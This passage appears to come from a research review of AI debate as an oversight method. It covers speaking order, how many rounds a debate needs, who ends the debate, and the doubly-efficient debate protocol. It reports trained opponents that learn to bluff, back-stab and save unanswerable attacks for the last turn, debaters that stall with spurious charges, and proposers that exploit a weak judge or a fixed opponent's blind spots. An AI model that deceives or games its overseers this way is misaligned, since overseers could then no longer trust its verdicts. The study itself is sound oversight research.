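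Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but did not train any models with it. They also thought an evasive debater might get round it by never saying anything specific. The runs by Wells and colleagues suggest that forcing a debater to commit only helps if the judge holds contradictions against it. An opponent that back-stabs contradicts itself across its two speeches, even without cross-examination, and the weak judge still sided with it.

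### Speaking order in economic theory

Economists studied speaking order well before anyone trained models to debate. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, treat a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to extract information from two informed debaters who want opposite conclusions. In their example, each of five facts favours one side, and the right conclusion is the one most of them favour. The listener has time for only two arguments. Debaters cannot lie and can cite only facts in their own favour.

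The five facts can divide between the sides in 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the smallest number of wrong verdicts that each order of speaking allows, with the best possible rule for deciding who wins:

| Order of speaking | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| **One debater cites two facts** | 4 |
| **Both cite one fact simultaneously** | 5 |
| **One cites a fact and the other replies with one** | 3 |

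Taking turns works best because the listener can learn from what the second speaker leaves out. Under one of the best rules, a debater who cites fact 1 loses only if the other replies with fact 2. Fact 3 is just as informative, but replying with it fails because it suggests that the second debater could not cite fact 2. People seem to reason similarly. The economists asked 58 students how to answer a report that one television channel had the better programmes on Tuesday. About 69% preferred to cite a report in their favour about Wednesday rather than an equally good one about Thursday.

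In this model, adapting to the first speaker makes the verdict more accurate. But the listener's inference depends on the ban on lying, since a debater who could invent fact 2 would always cite it. The inference applies best to debates where the judge can verify the evidence, such as quotations from a story, and poorly to the bluffing Wells and colleagues observed.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that produces no mistakes. The first debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the second wins if it can prove that one of them isn't. The first debater can list three real facts only if it has the majority on its side. Otherwise, it has to include a false one. The second debater adapts fully and has the last word, like the opponent in the training runs, but these advantages do no harm because it must prove its objection.

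Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, study experts who can't prove their claims and who want to appear well informed rather than to win. Each has a private hint about which of two decisions is right, and each speaks once, in front of the others. An expert whose hint is correct 70% of the time reports it honestly only while neither decision is more than 70% likely to be right, given the earlier speeches. Beyond that point, a hint that contradicts the majority is more likely to be wrong than right, so the expert agrees with the majority to protect their reputation, and their speech gives the listener no new information.

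A common remedy is to let the least expert speak first, as the lesser judges did in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this can fail. In their example, four experts have hints that are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose the three weaker experts' hints point to conviction and the best expert's hint points to acquittal. Together, the four hints make conviction the better decision, with a probability of 62.5%. If the experts speak from least to most expert, the first two agree on conviction. The third would then agree with them whatever its hint, so the listener ignores it, and the best expert tips the decision to acquittal. If the best expert speaks third instead, its disagreement reopens the question, the remaining expert reports its hint honestly, and the listener convicts.

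With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order draws out all the useful information, because once the first two agree, everyone else follows. Having the experts report simultaneously solves this when the two decisions look equally likely to be right at the start. When one already looks more likely, it can be better to let a strong expert speak first, because if it disagrees with that decision, a weaker expert may be confident enough to speak honestly. In a similar model with two experts, *Information aggregation and the order of speech* finds that letting them choose when to speak serves the decision maker better than any fixed order.

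These results apply more directly to cooperating experts, such as those in the study by Jiang and colleagues, than to debaters rewarded for disagreeing. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider experts who favour one decision. When a neutral expert would follow the majority, a speaker with a moderate bias towards the unpopular side can be informative because it is willing to report contrary evidence. A speaker with an extreme bias argues for its side whatever it knows, so the listener learns nothing from the fact that it objects. An opponent trained to attack every answer also objects whatever it knows, so the judge can learn only from the content of its critique.

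## How many rounds a debate needs

A judge who cannot tell whether a critique is fair might do better if the proposer could answer it. The opponent could then respond, and the exchange could continue indefinitely. Complexity theory gives a reason to want long debates, but in most experiments the first critique helps more than anything said after it. Here, a turn is one statement by one debater, and a round is one turn from each.

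### What each extra turn adds in theory

A simple game shows why more turns in a debate can help a limited judge. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The proposer claims that the player who moves first can win from a pile of four. The judge knows the rules but cannot plan ahead.

The claim is true if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that takes the last stone. The proposer removes one stone, leaving three. If the opponent then takes one, the proposer takes two, and if the opponent takes two, the proposer takes one. The judge could not have evaluated the first move alone, but after three moves it only has to see who took the last stone. With 31 stones, the opponent has 1,024 possible sequences of replies to the proposer's best play, but the debate follows only one of them and ends after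 21 moves.

Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the table, q is the question, x is a statement by the proposer, and y is a statement by the opponent.

| Turns | What the debate can establish | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | H(q) | P |
| **1** | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
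| **2** | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| **n** | The same pattern with n alternating statements | n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| **Polynomially many** | The same pattern, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

P contains the problems this judge can solve alone, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that each row of the table adds harder problems to those in the row above. Training a proposer with a judge and no opponent corresponds to the one-turn row. Adding a critique corresponds to the two-turn row, and adding a rebuttal after that corresponds to the three-turn row.

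When the number of turns can grow with the question, a short debate can settle a very large calculation. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to about a million. The proposer gives a total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. After about 20 halvings, the debaters disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one round.

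These results assume perfect play. The player who moves first from a pile of three stones should lose, but if the proposer takes one stone and the opponent mistakenly takes one too, the proposer takes the last stone and the judge accepts a false claim. The theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistake about the final position. Irving and colleagues describe their results only as analogies, and do not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. An extra turn does no harm in the theory, because a suitable judge can ignore it, but it may sway a real judge.

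### When the debaters run out of turns

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies what happens when a debate is too short. In its "feature debate", a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, describes the world. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on some of these features. Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge can check a feature, so a debater gains nothing by lying about one.

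After each revelation, the judge updates its estimate of the answer by the rules of probability, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate wins. If the estimate is 0.7 and the answers were 0.8 and 0.2, the first debater is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, so the first gains the difference, 0.4, and the second loses the same amount.

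If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate always produces the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether three dials are all set to exactly 1, and they are. Each dial could have had any value between 0 and 1, so the judge considers it practically impossible that an unseen dial is set to exactly 1. With three turns, the honest debater reveals all three dials and wins. With two turns, the dishonest debater can keep the third dial hidden by talking about something else, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 and the wrong answer wins.

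Other questions keep the judge uncertain until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 switches are on, where each is equally likely to be on or off. The last unseen switch could always reverse the answer, so the judge's estimate stays at 0.5. Neither debater can reveal every switch alone, and each does best by answering 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whatever the truth. If the judge expects most switches to be off, it becomes confident too early. It then reverses its verdict each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, so the result depends on when the debate stops. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order, because a large change in the rewards means the debate probably tracks the truth poorly.

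A debater may also stall by raising problems that sound serious but can be explained. Suppose the honest debater needs five turns to prove its case, while the other debater can make a damaging charge in one turn that takes three turns to answer. If each side has 12 turns, four charges use up all of the honest debater's turns and leave the other debater with eight. Doubling the length of the debate doesn't help if the supply of charges is unlimited, since eight charges use up all 24 turns. If only four charges exist, the honest debater can answer them all and prove its case in 17 turns. More turns therefore help only if the honest debater can eventually finish its explanations.

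Shorter debates can work well when each argument is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The arguments then add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where 0 means that both answers are equally likely. Suppose the arguments for a claim have strengths of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and those against have strengths of 4 and 1. If each side uses its strongest arguments first, the judge's belief changes as follows:

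| Arguments allowed per side | Total for minus total against | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |
| **2** | 5 − 5 = 0 | 50% |
| **3** | 6 − 5 = 1 | 73% |
| **5** | 8 − 5 = 3 | 95% |

The shortest debate favours the side with the single best argument, while longer debates give the side with more evidence time to catch up. Stalling doesn't work here because no argument needs a reply. Speaking order also makes no difference.

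Feature debate leaves out much of what debaters do in ordinary language. A debater using ordinary language can make a general claim, such as that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other side can test it against particular details. Kovařík and Carey expect such commitments to shorten debates and favour the side that describes the world consistently.

### Early tests of a second round

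The first experiments with people found no benefit from one or two rounds of debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing explanations for a correct and an incorrect answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then chose between the answers, and seeing the explanations did not help them choose correctly.

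This result might have occurred because nobody had challenged the misleading explanation. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still performed about as well without the arguments as with them. The problem may have been the quality of the debates rather than their length, because Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between strong human debaters did help.

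Debates between models gave a similar result. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained an additional model for debates in which each side spoke once. Judges were as accurate after these debates as after debates with two speeches per side, although they read less. This agrees with the study's other finding that most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from judges hearing both cases.

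*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested up to five rounds on a different task, detecting unsafe output from language models. It measured agreement with the reference labels by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.73 after three. It fell slightly after four rounds, though it still rounded to 0.73, and was 0.72 after five. The first round accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement and more than doubled the cost. The paper attributes the later decline to noise and accumulated errors, but a drop of about 0.01 could also be chance.

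### When a rebuttal helps

Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of rebuttals by removing them. In their full debates, the proposer gives an answer, and then both debaters speak in two rounds. In the shorter version, the judge sees only the opening positions. On the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, with no measurable difference in quality. On the other two pairings, neither version helped.

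Where debate helped, the opponent was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge usually checked the opponent's claims. If an opponent points out that a program fails on a particular input, a judge who can trace the program by hand doesn't need the proposer's reply. The opponents in this study also had little reason to bluff, because they were free to agree and nobody had trained them to win. Their mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers, which a rebuttal from the proposer can't correct.

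Rebuttals may be worth more in training, because training produces opponents that bluff. Using the weakened judge described earlier, Kenton and colleagues compared three versions of their Google DeepMind runs: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal. Each additional turn kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer and made the proposer more accurate on new problems. With a rebuttal, the proposer came close to the accuracy that the standard judge achieved with a critique alone.

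The gain came even though only about a third of the training in the three-turn version went into solutions, compared with half in the two-turn version. The opponent's bluffs easily swayed the judge when it saw only a critique, but it focused more on the mathematics when it also saw a rebuttal. With a rebuttal, its verdicts still became less accurate during training, at about the same rate as the standard judge's verdicts did without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more for the proposer's accuracy than how accurate the verdicts are at the start.

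Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage from a rebuttal. That judge worked through the solution and critique step by step, and its verdicts were already reliable without one.

The number of turns also determines who speaks last. In the Google DeepMind runs, the proposer took the third and final turn. The runs by Wells and colleagues added a fourth turn, so the opponent spoke last again, and it learned to save its attack for the end. The weakened judge may therefore have benefited partly from the change of last speaker. Neither experiment separates the effect of who speaks last from the effect of a longer exchange.

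### Searching a tree of possible debates

Arcadia Alignment studied critiques and rebuttals without training any models. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main debater. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then read each debate and answered "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution was correct. The score was the judge's probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".

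The result is a tree that starts with the solutions and branches into critiques and rebuttals. The calculation begins at the ends of the branches. It scores each critique against the rebuttals, then each solution against the critiques, which gives the solutions with the highest scores. At each stage, the player whose turn it is can choose at random or favour its better options.

The strength of this choice depends on n, the number of options the player draws at random, with repeats allowed, before keeping the best. A solution ranked r-th from the bottom among 50 has a (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ chance of being selected. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and the top five together have 65%, so raising n imitates more training. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is correct.

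The main test used 28 questions that Sonnet could solve only some of the time. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof). The prompts required the opponent to attack every solution and the proposer to defend its solution in the rebuttal. Neither was allowed to concede.

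Without an opponent, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critique counteracted this exploitation of the judge on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and more of the selected solutions were correct.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to side with the proposer. The pattern was broadly the same with other debaters and judges. It also held on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet got right only some of the time, where the rebuttal helped even more on the puzzles.

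Longer debates also use more computation, which might have explained the gains. To test this, the team gave proposers without an opponent enough extra thinking to match the computation used in the longest debates. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but it did worse on Lean. Arcadia Alignment concludes that the Lean problems mainly require a longer chain of reasoning before the proposer answers.

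A likely reason a rebuttal made things worse than a critique alone is that the judge could not check what the proposer said. A proof in Lean may fail because a theorem it cites isn't in the software's library, or has a slightly different form there. The opponent can say the theorem is missing and the proposer can insist that it exists, but the judge can't look it up or run the proof. In a programming debate, by contrast, the proposer can trace its code on a small input, and the judge can follow the steps.

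A rebuttal therefore seems most useful when the judge cannot settle a critique alone but can with the proposer's help. It adds little if the judge can already check the critique, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues, or if the judge can check neither side, since the rebuttal is then one more unsupported claim. This account fits less well with a result from Arcadia Alignment, where letting the judge reason before voting on programming problems made proposers without an opponent more accurate but changed little else. Reasoning evidently did not let this judge do without what the stronger debaters told it.

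### Does the opponent have to learn?

The studies disagree about whether a developer has to train the opponent. When Arcadia Alignment favoured the opponent's strongest critiques, the proposer was about as accurate as with the opponent's ordinary ones. In the Google DeepMind runs, fixed opponents did no better than no opponent, so Kenton and colleagues called it essential to train the proposer and opponent together.

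In Arcadia Alignment's experiments on the programming problems with both a critique and a rebuttal, stronger critiques appeared to help slightly when the proposer's solutions were also strongly selected, but the uncertainty was too large to tell. Small effects are hard to detect with this method because strong selection makes the result depend on only a few of the 50 critiques. Sonnet also wrote its critiques without private reasoning, so it sometimes raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge may have stopped believing it.

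Results also varied between problems. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by giving an example on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critiques gave no failing example, and selecting them reduced accuracy.

One of the successful critiques shows that this selection can reward a wrong calculation that supports a correct verdict. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree with several equal arms, starting at the centre. The proposer guessed a formula from a single example. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. An ordinary critique also gave 6 but described the match as accidental, and the judge remained 59% confident in the solution. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one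 end and the walker then needs four more steps on average to reach the other.

A follow-up comment on the post distinguished two ways in which extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's score over many critiques gives a more reliable picture of a solution, while selecting the strongest critique tests whether the solution can survive it. Averaging had a large effect, and selection had little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The invented scores below show why both could matter:

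| | Scores after three critiques | Average | Score after the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Wrong, flaw easy to find** | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Wrong, flaw hard to find** | 0.90, 0.90, 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Averaging over critiques is enough to rank the correct answer above the one with an obvious flaw. But the answer with a hidden flaw has the highest average, because most critiques miss the flaw, and only the strongest critique puts that answer below the correct one. If most wrong answers in the experiment had obvious flaws, training the opponent would have added little.

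The fixed opponent in the tree contributed the average of 50 critiques per solution, whereas the one in the Google DeepMind method gives each sampled solution a single critique. If scores typically vary by 0.25 from one critique to another, averaging 50 of them reduces the error to about 0.035. Training can average out the noise from single critiques over many updates, but learning which solutions are better takes longer.

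A trained proposer can also learn a fixed opponent's blind spots and exploit them on every question, whereas the proposer in the tree selects from existing solutions and cannot carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect such exploitation and suggests that a stronger opponent may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one.

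If that were the whole explanation, a fixed opponent should have helped the Google DeepMind proposer at first and stopped helping later. Kenton and colleagues don't describe such a pattern, but they also don't report accuracy figures for these runs or the fixed opponents' instructions. Those instructions could matter a good deal, because the opponent in the tree had to attack every solution, while a fixed opponent with the default Google DeepMind prompt would have kept conceding when it thought a solution was correct. The tasks also differed, and a failing input for a program may be easier to explain to a judge than an error in a mathematical argument.

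A direct test would train the same proposer twice, once against a fixed opponent and once against one that learns, with the same instructions and the same number of critiques per solution. Training would have to continue well past peak accuracy, because that is when the accuracy of a proposer that has learned a fixed opponent's weaknesses should start to fall. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

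## Who ends the debate and what ending it costs

The experiments on debate length fixed the number of turns in advance. A protocol can also let the judge or the opponent end the debate, or end it once the remaining dispute is small enough to check. This choice affects what each debater gains by making a claim now instead of later.

| What ends the debate | Behaviour it rewards | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
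| **A fixed limit** | Saving a claim that could not survive a reply | The last claim goes unanswered |
| **The judge's decision** | Convincing the judge early | The judge stops too soon or never stops |
| **The opponent's challenge to a step** | Challenging only a step that will fail a check | The opponent misses the faulty step |
| **A dispute small enough to check** | Following an error to its source | Some disputes don't shrink |

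### A limit known in advance

Many experiments have a fixed number of rounds, and the debaters know what it is. Carro and colleagues told each debater in the prompt that there would be three rounds and warned against ending an argument with a conclusion because "more debate rounds will follow".

A debater who knows which round is last knows when the other side can't reply. In the earlier invented example about the last word, a made-up fault persuades the judge 40% of the time without a reply and 10% with one, while a real error persuades the judge 80% of the time without a reply and 70% with one. The debater should therefore save a made-up fault for the final turn, but has less reason to hold back a real error.

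An unpredictable ending would make it less useful to save a claim for the last turn. Suppose that the debate has a one-in-four chance of ending after each round and that the other side answers any claim if the debate continues. A made-up fault then succeeds 17.5% of the time (a quarter of 40% plus three quarters of 10%), whichever round it comes in, and a debater who waits may never get to use it. Pointing out a real error succeeds 72.5% of the time, about four times as often as inventing one, compared with twice as often in a known last turn.

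The debaters also have opposing incentives about when to stop. Suppose the judge gives the proposer's answer a 30% chance of being right and will rule for the more likely answer. The proposer would lose if the debate ended now, so it benefits from another round whether its answer is right or wrong, and it may start stalling. The opponent is ahead and benefits from stopping. If either debater could extend the debate, the one who was behind would always do so, and every debate would run to the maximum length.

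This changes if each debater's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer. A proposer whose answer is at 30% then gains from another round only if it expects that probability to rise. If further argument tends to favour the truth, a proposer with a correct answer would want to continue even at 70%, while one with a wrong answer would rather stop at 30% than fall to 20%.

### Charging the judge for each round

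Letting the judge end the debate takes that decision away from both debaters, but the judge then needs a reason to stop. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) penalized the judge for each extra round. Their debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who argued over difficult questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

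The judge first stated how likely each answer seemed. The debaters then wrote opening statements simultaneously, and after that the judge and the two debaters took turns. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and had to give new probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge then either continued or ended the debate.

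The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished with 80% on the correct answer scored −0.42. One who finished with 80% on the wrong answer scored −2.42. The score affected only a place on a leaderboard, since the judges earned an hourly wage.

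Michael and colleagues included the penalty because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story to the judge, who would then no longer be a non-expert. They did not apply it to the debaters, because a debater who expected to lose could have raised its score by losing faster, perhaps by arguing badly. Under the penalty, a debater who could keep 30% of the judge's probability by arguing for three more rounds would score −1.89, but would score −1.84 by letting the judge stop immediately at 28%.

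A simpler score, which uses accuracy instead of its logarithm, shows when a judge should continue a debate. Suppose a judge expects to be right 70% of the time if the debate ends now, and each round subtracts 0.05 from the score. If another round would raise accuracy to 78%, the gain of 0.08 exceeds the penalty and the judge should continue. If it would raise accuracy only to 73%, the judge should stop. The logarithmic score leads to the same decisions if the judge's confidence matches these accuracies, because the expected gains are then 0.12 and 0.04.

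A judge who looks only one round ahead can stop too early, though. If the next round would raise accuracy to 73% but the one after it would raise it to 85%, the two rounds together gain 0.15 for a penalty of 0.10, so the judge should continue. This could easily happen when the next round contains an accusation that the judge cannot assess until the other side replies.

The value of another round also depends on the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts, so a judge penalized for each one should usually have stopped after the first critique. The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' tests gained from each extra turn, so it had more reason to continue.

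### When human judges stopped

Debates gave human judges better results in less time than consultancies with assigned answers:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accuracy** | 84% | 74% |
| **Average rounds** | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| **Share of the story revealed** | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| **Average judge score** | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Judges in consultancies could have stopped earlier but chose to go on, so a shortage of time doesn't explain their lower accuracy. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is 0.24 better than the average after a consultancy. The penalty for four rounds accounts for up to 0.20 of that difference. Judges gained so little, despite being right in three quarters of consultancies, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

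The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant, and Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through the project. The difference also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts, with judges right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers.

When judges decide when to stop, they can end a debate before hearing a rebuttal. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round. Opening statements were simultaneous, so neither debater had yet answered the other. In another 8%, the judge had just switched to the other answer and stopped before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. A late surprise can therefore still go unanswered if it both changes the judge's mind and persuades the judge to stop.

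These percentages cover only about 25 debates with wrong verdicts, so premature endings account for about eight of them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first and whenever the judge changes their mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily.

Overconfidence probably also contributed, because an overconfident judge underestimates the value of another round. Judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right 88% of the time. Learning the answer for certain would gain a judge at most 0.29 points on average if the judge had a 95% chance of being right, but up to 0.53 points if the chance was 88%.

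Computing the score also requires knowing the correct answer. Experimenters can use it to train or motivate judges on questions with known answers, but they cannot apply it to the questions debate is meant for.

### Asking a model judge for a reason

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, adapted this design for a model judge. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. They mainly wanted to test whether adding random noise to the debaters' choices or feedback would improve the results.

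After each round, the judge had to begin its reply with a marker meaning either "continue" or "vote". To continue, it had to explain briefly why it needed more information. It could also question the debaters or comment on their arguments. The prompt told it to finish in "as few rounds as possible" without losing much accuracy, and to take no more than five. In the fifth round, another message told it that it had to vote.

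The judge nearly always continued until the fifth round. Without added noise, its probabilities often stayed close to 50% for both answers, and in some debates it gave no verdict even at the end. Letting the judge choose when to stop therefore made little difference compared with a fixed limit of five rounds.

Requiring a reason did little to limit the debates, probably because a language model can always produce a plausible one and loses nothing by doing so. Unlike the human judges, GPT-3.5 had no numerical penalty for continuing. But the comparison doesn't show that a penalty would have worked, because this judge was a weak model by current standards and its debaters argued less well than people.

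In later systems, a program or a trained model decides when to stop. Most of these systems are built for a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question to find an answer together. According to *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a fixed number of rounds wastes computation on easy questions, where models often agree after one round, while even five rounds may not be enough for hard ones. In its method, a model rates how closely the participants agree after each round, and a statistical rule determines whether to stop. The method is meant to save computation and does not improve answers by itself.

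Ending a debate when the debaters agree would be risky in oversight. Two debaters may agree on a wrong answer, as the experts in the study by Jiang and colleagues often did, and debaters with opposing rewards may never agree. A judge should stop the debate when another round is unlikely to improve the verdict, though this is harder to measure than agreement.

*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains one model to decide when to stop a debate and to give the final answer, then tests the two skills separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the complete system averaged 57.3% over five question sets. When the model only gave the answer, after a fixed three rounds, the average was 51.9%. When it only chose when to stop, the average was 52.3% if a majority vote decided the answer and 54.1% if another model did. Stopping at a good moment seems to help most when the model that stops the debate can also make good use of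 the arguments. This would fit the human judges' mistakes, since judges who stopped too early had often trusted a one-sided argument.

### Letting the opponent challenge one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first released in 2023) lets the opponent end the debate by challenging a single step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater need only limited computation. A dishonest debater should usually lose even with unlimited computing power.

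One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes human judgement, and people will disagree. The protocol therefore treats each judgement as random, with some probability that a person would say yes. The proposer claims that the whole procedure would give "yes" with probability at least two thirds, and the opponent disputes this.

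The debate goes through the T steps of the procedure in order:

1. The proposer reports the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Each player supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is no greater than the reported probability, the step comes out as "yes". Otherwise it comes out as "no".
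4. The opponent either lets the debate continue or aborts it, claiming that the reported probability is wrong.

If the opponent aborts, the judge checks only the probability at that step and decides the whole debate on it. If the opponent never aborts, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The players draw the random number together because a proposer who drew it alone could report every probability honestly and still choose the outcomes it wanted. As long as one player picks a number uniformly at random, the combined number is uniformly random too.

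In the caffeine review, the proposer might report a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent aborts there, raters look at that study and don't have to read the rest of the review. If close to 75% of them see the flaw, the proposer wins, and otherwise the opponent wins.

### How close the proposer has to be

The permitted error depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in individual judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability behind every judgement changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. K is small when the final answer is an average of many judgements, but large when it depends on whether the number of yes judgements is odd, because changing any one of them reverses the result.

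The paper sets d = ⌈150K⌉, which means 150K rounded up to a whole number. After an abort, the judge takes

r = 192 d² log 100

samples of human judgement on the challenged step, using the natural logarithm. The proposer loses if the average of these samples differs from the reported probability by

1/(4d)

or more, and wins otherwise.

When K is 1, d is 150, so the reported probability has to be within about 0.0017 of the judge's estimate. The judge needs about 20 million samples to measure it that precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the number of human judgements as constant, and it does stay the same whether the task has a thousand steps or a billion. But these formulas come from a proof and are not a practical recommendation. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust if in doubt.

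An honest player has to do more work than the judge. An honest proposer estimates every probability it reports, and an honest opponent re-estimates them all to find errors. Each player uses 192d² log(100T) samples per step, which is about 50 million when K is 1 and the debate has a thousand steps. The theory assumes that a model can predict human judgements by itself, so the players do not ask people for these samples.

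The honest player needs more samples per step than the judge because it has to get all T steps right, whereas the judge checks only one. Increasing T from a thousand to a million raises the honest player's work per step by about 60% and leaves the judge's unchanged. The honest player's total work grows in proportion to K²T log T and the judge's grows with K², so the protocol saves the judge effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

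### Why a false challenge loses

An honest proposer's estimate of any given step is almost certainly within 1/(8d) of the true probability. After a challenge, the judge's estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98% of the time. When both are that close, they differ by less than 1/(4d), so the proposer wins. A false challenge therefore gives the opponent at most about a 2% chance of winning.

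The opponent usually does better by staying silent. Even when the proposer's claim is correct, the procedure can return "no" up to a third of the time, and the opponent then wins without challenging anything. A false challenge makes sense only once the random outcomes have left the opponent with less than a 2% chance of winning by staying silent.

In the debates where conceding meant almost certain defeat, opponents learned to attack everything. Here, the opponent loses nothing by staying silent, and if it bluffs, the bluff leads to a measurement that the opponent can't influence. It can also make only one challenge, so it can't raise many weak objections.

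An honest opponent aborts the debate when its own probability estimate differs from the proposer's by at least 1/(2d). If the proposer's reported probability is wrong by 3/(4d) or more, the opponent almost always notices, and the judge then rules against the proposer at least 98% of the time. Smaller errors may go unnoticed, but even if the proposer makes one at every step, together they change the probability of the final answer by less than 1/150.

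With all of these risks combined, a proposer with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time if it plays honestly, and one with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent. Repeating the debate widens the gap. If each debate has a 60% chance of a correct verdict, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is correct about 98% of the time.

The guarantee requires both players to predict human judgements extremely accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models' ability. It also requires that a patient person be able to check the reasoning step by step, at least in principle. The final check measures what people would say about a step, so it cannot correct a mistake that most people make.

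The opponent's silence also matters more after training than during it. In training, real people settle each challenge. In use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without human feedback and trust the proposer's output unless the opponent aborts. A user then can't tell whether a silent opponent checked every step and found no error, or missed one. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue more generally in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate conveys to the judge.

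### Ending at a single step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a simpler protocol for calculations with no randomness. The proposer gives the state of the calculation at its halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step remains, as in the example of counting primes. The judge checks that step and checks that each state the proposer gave has a valid form.

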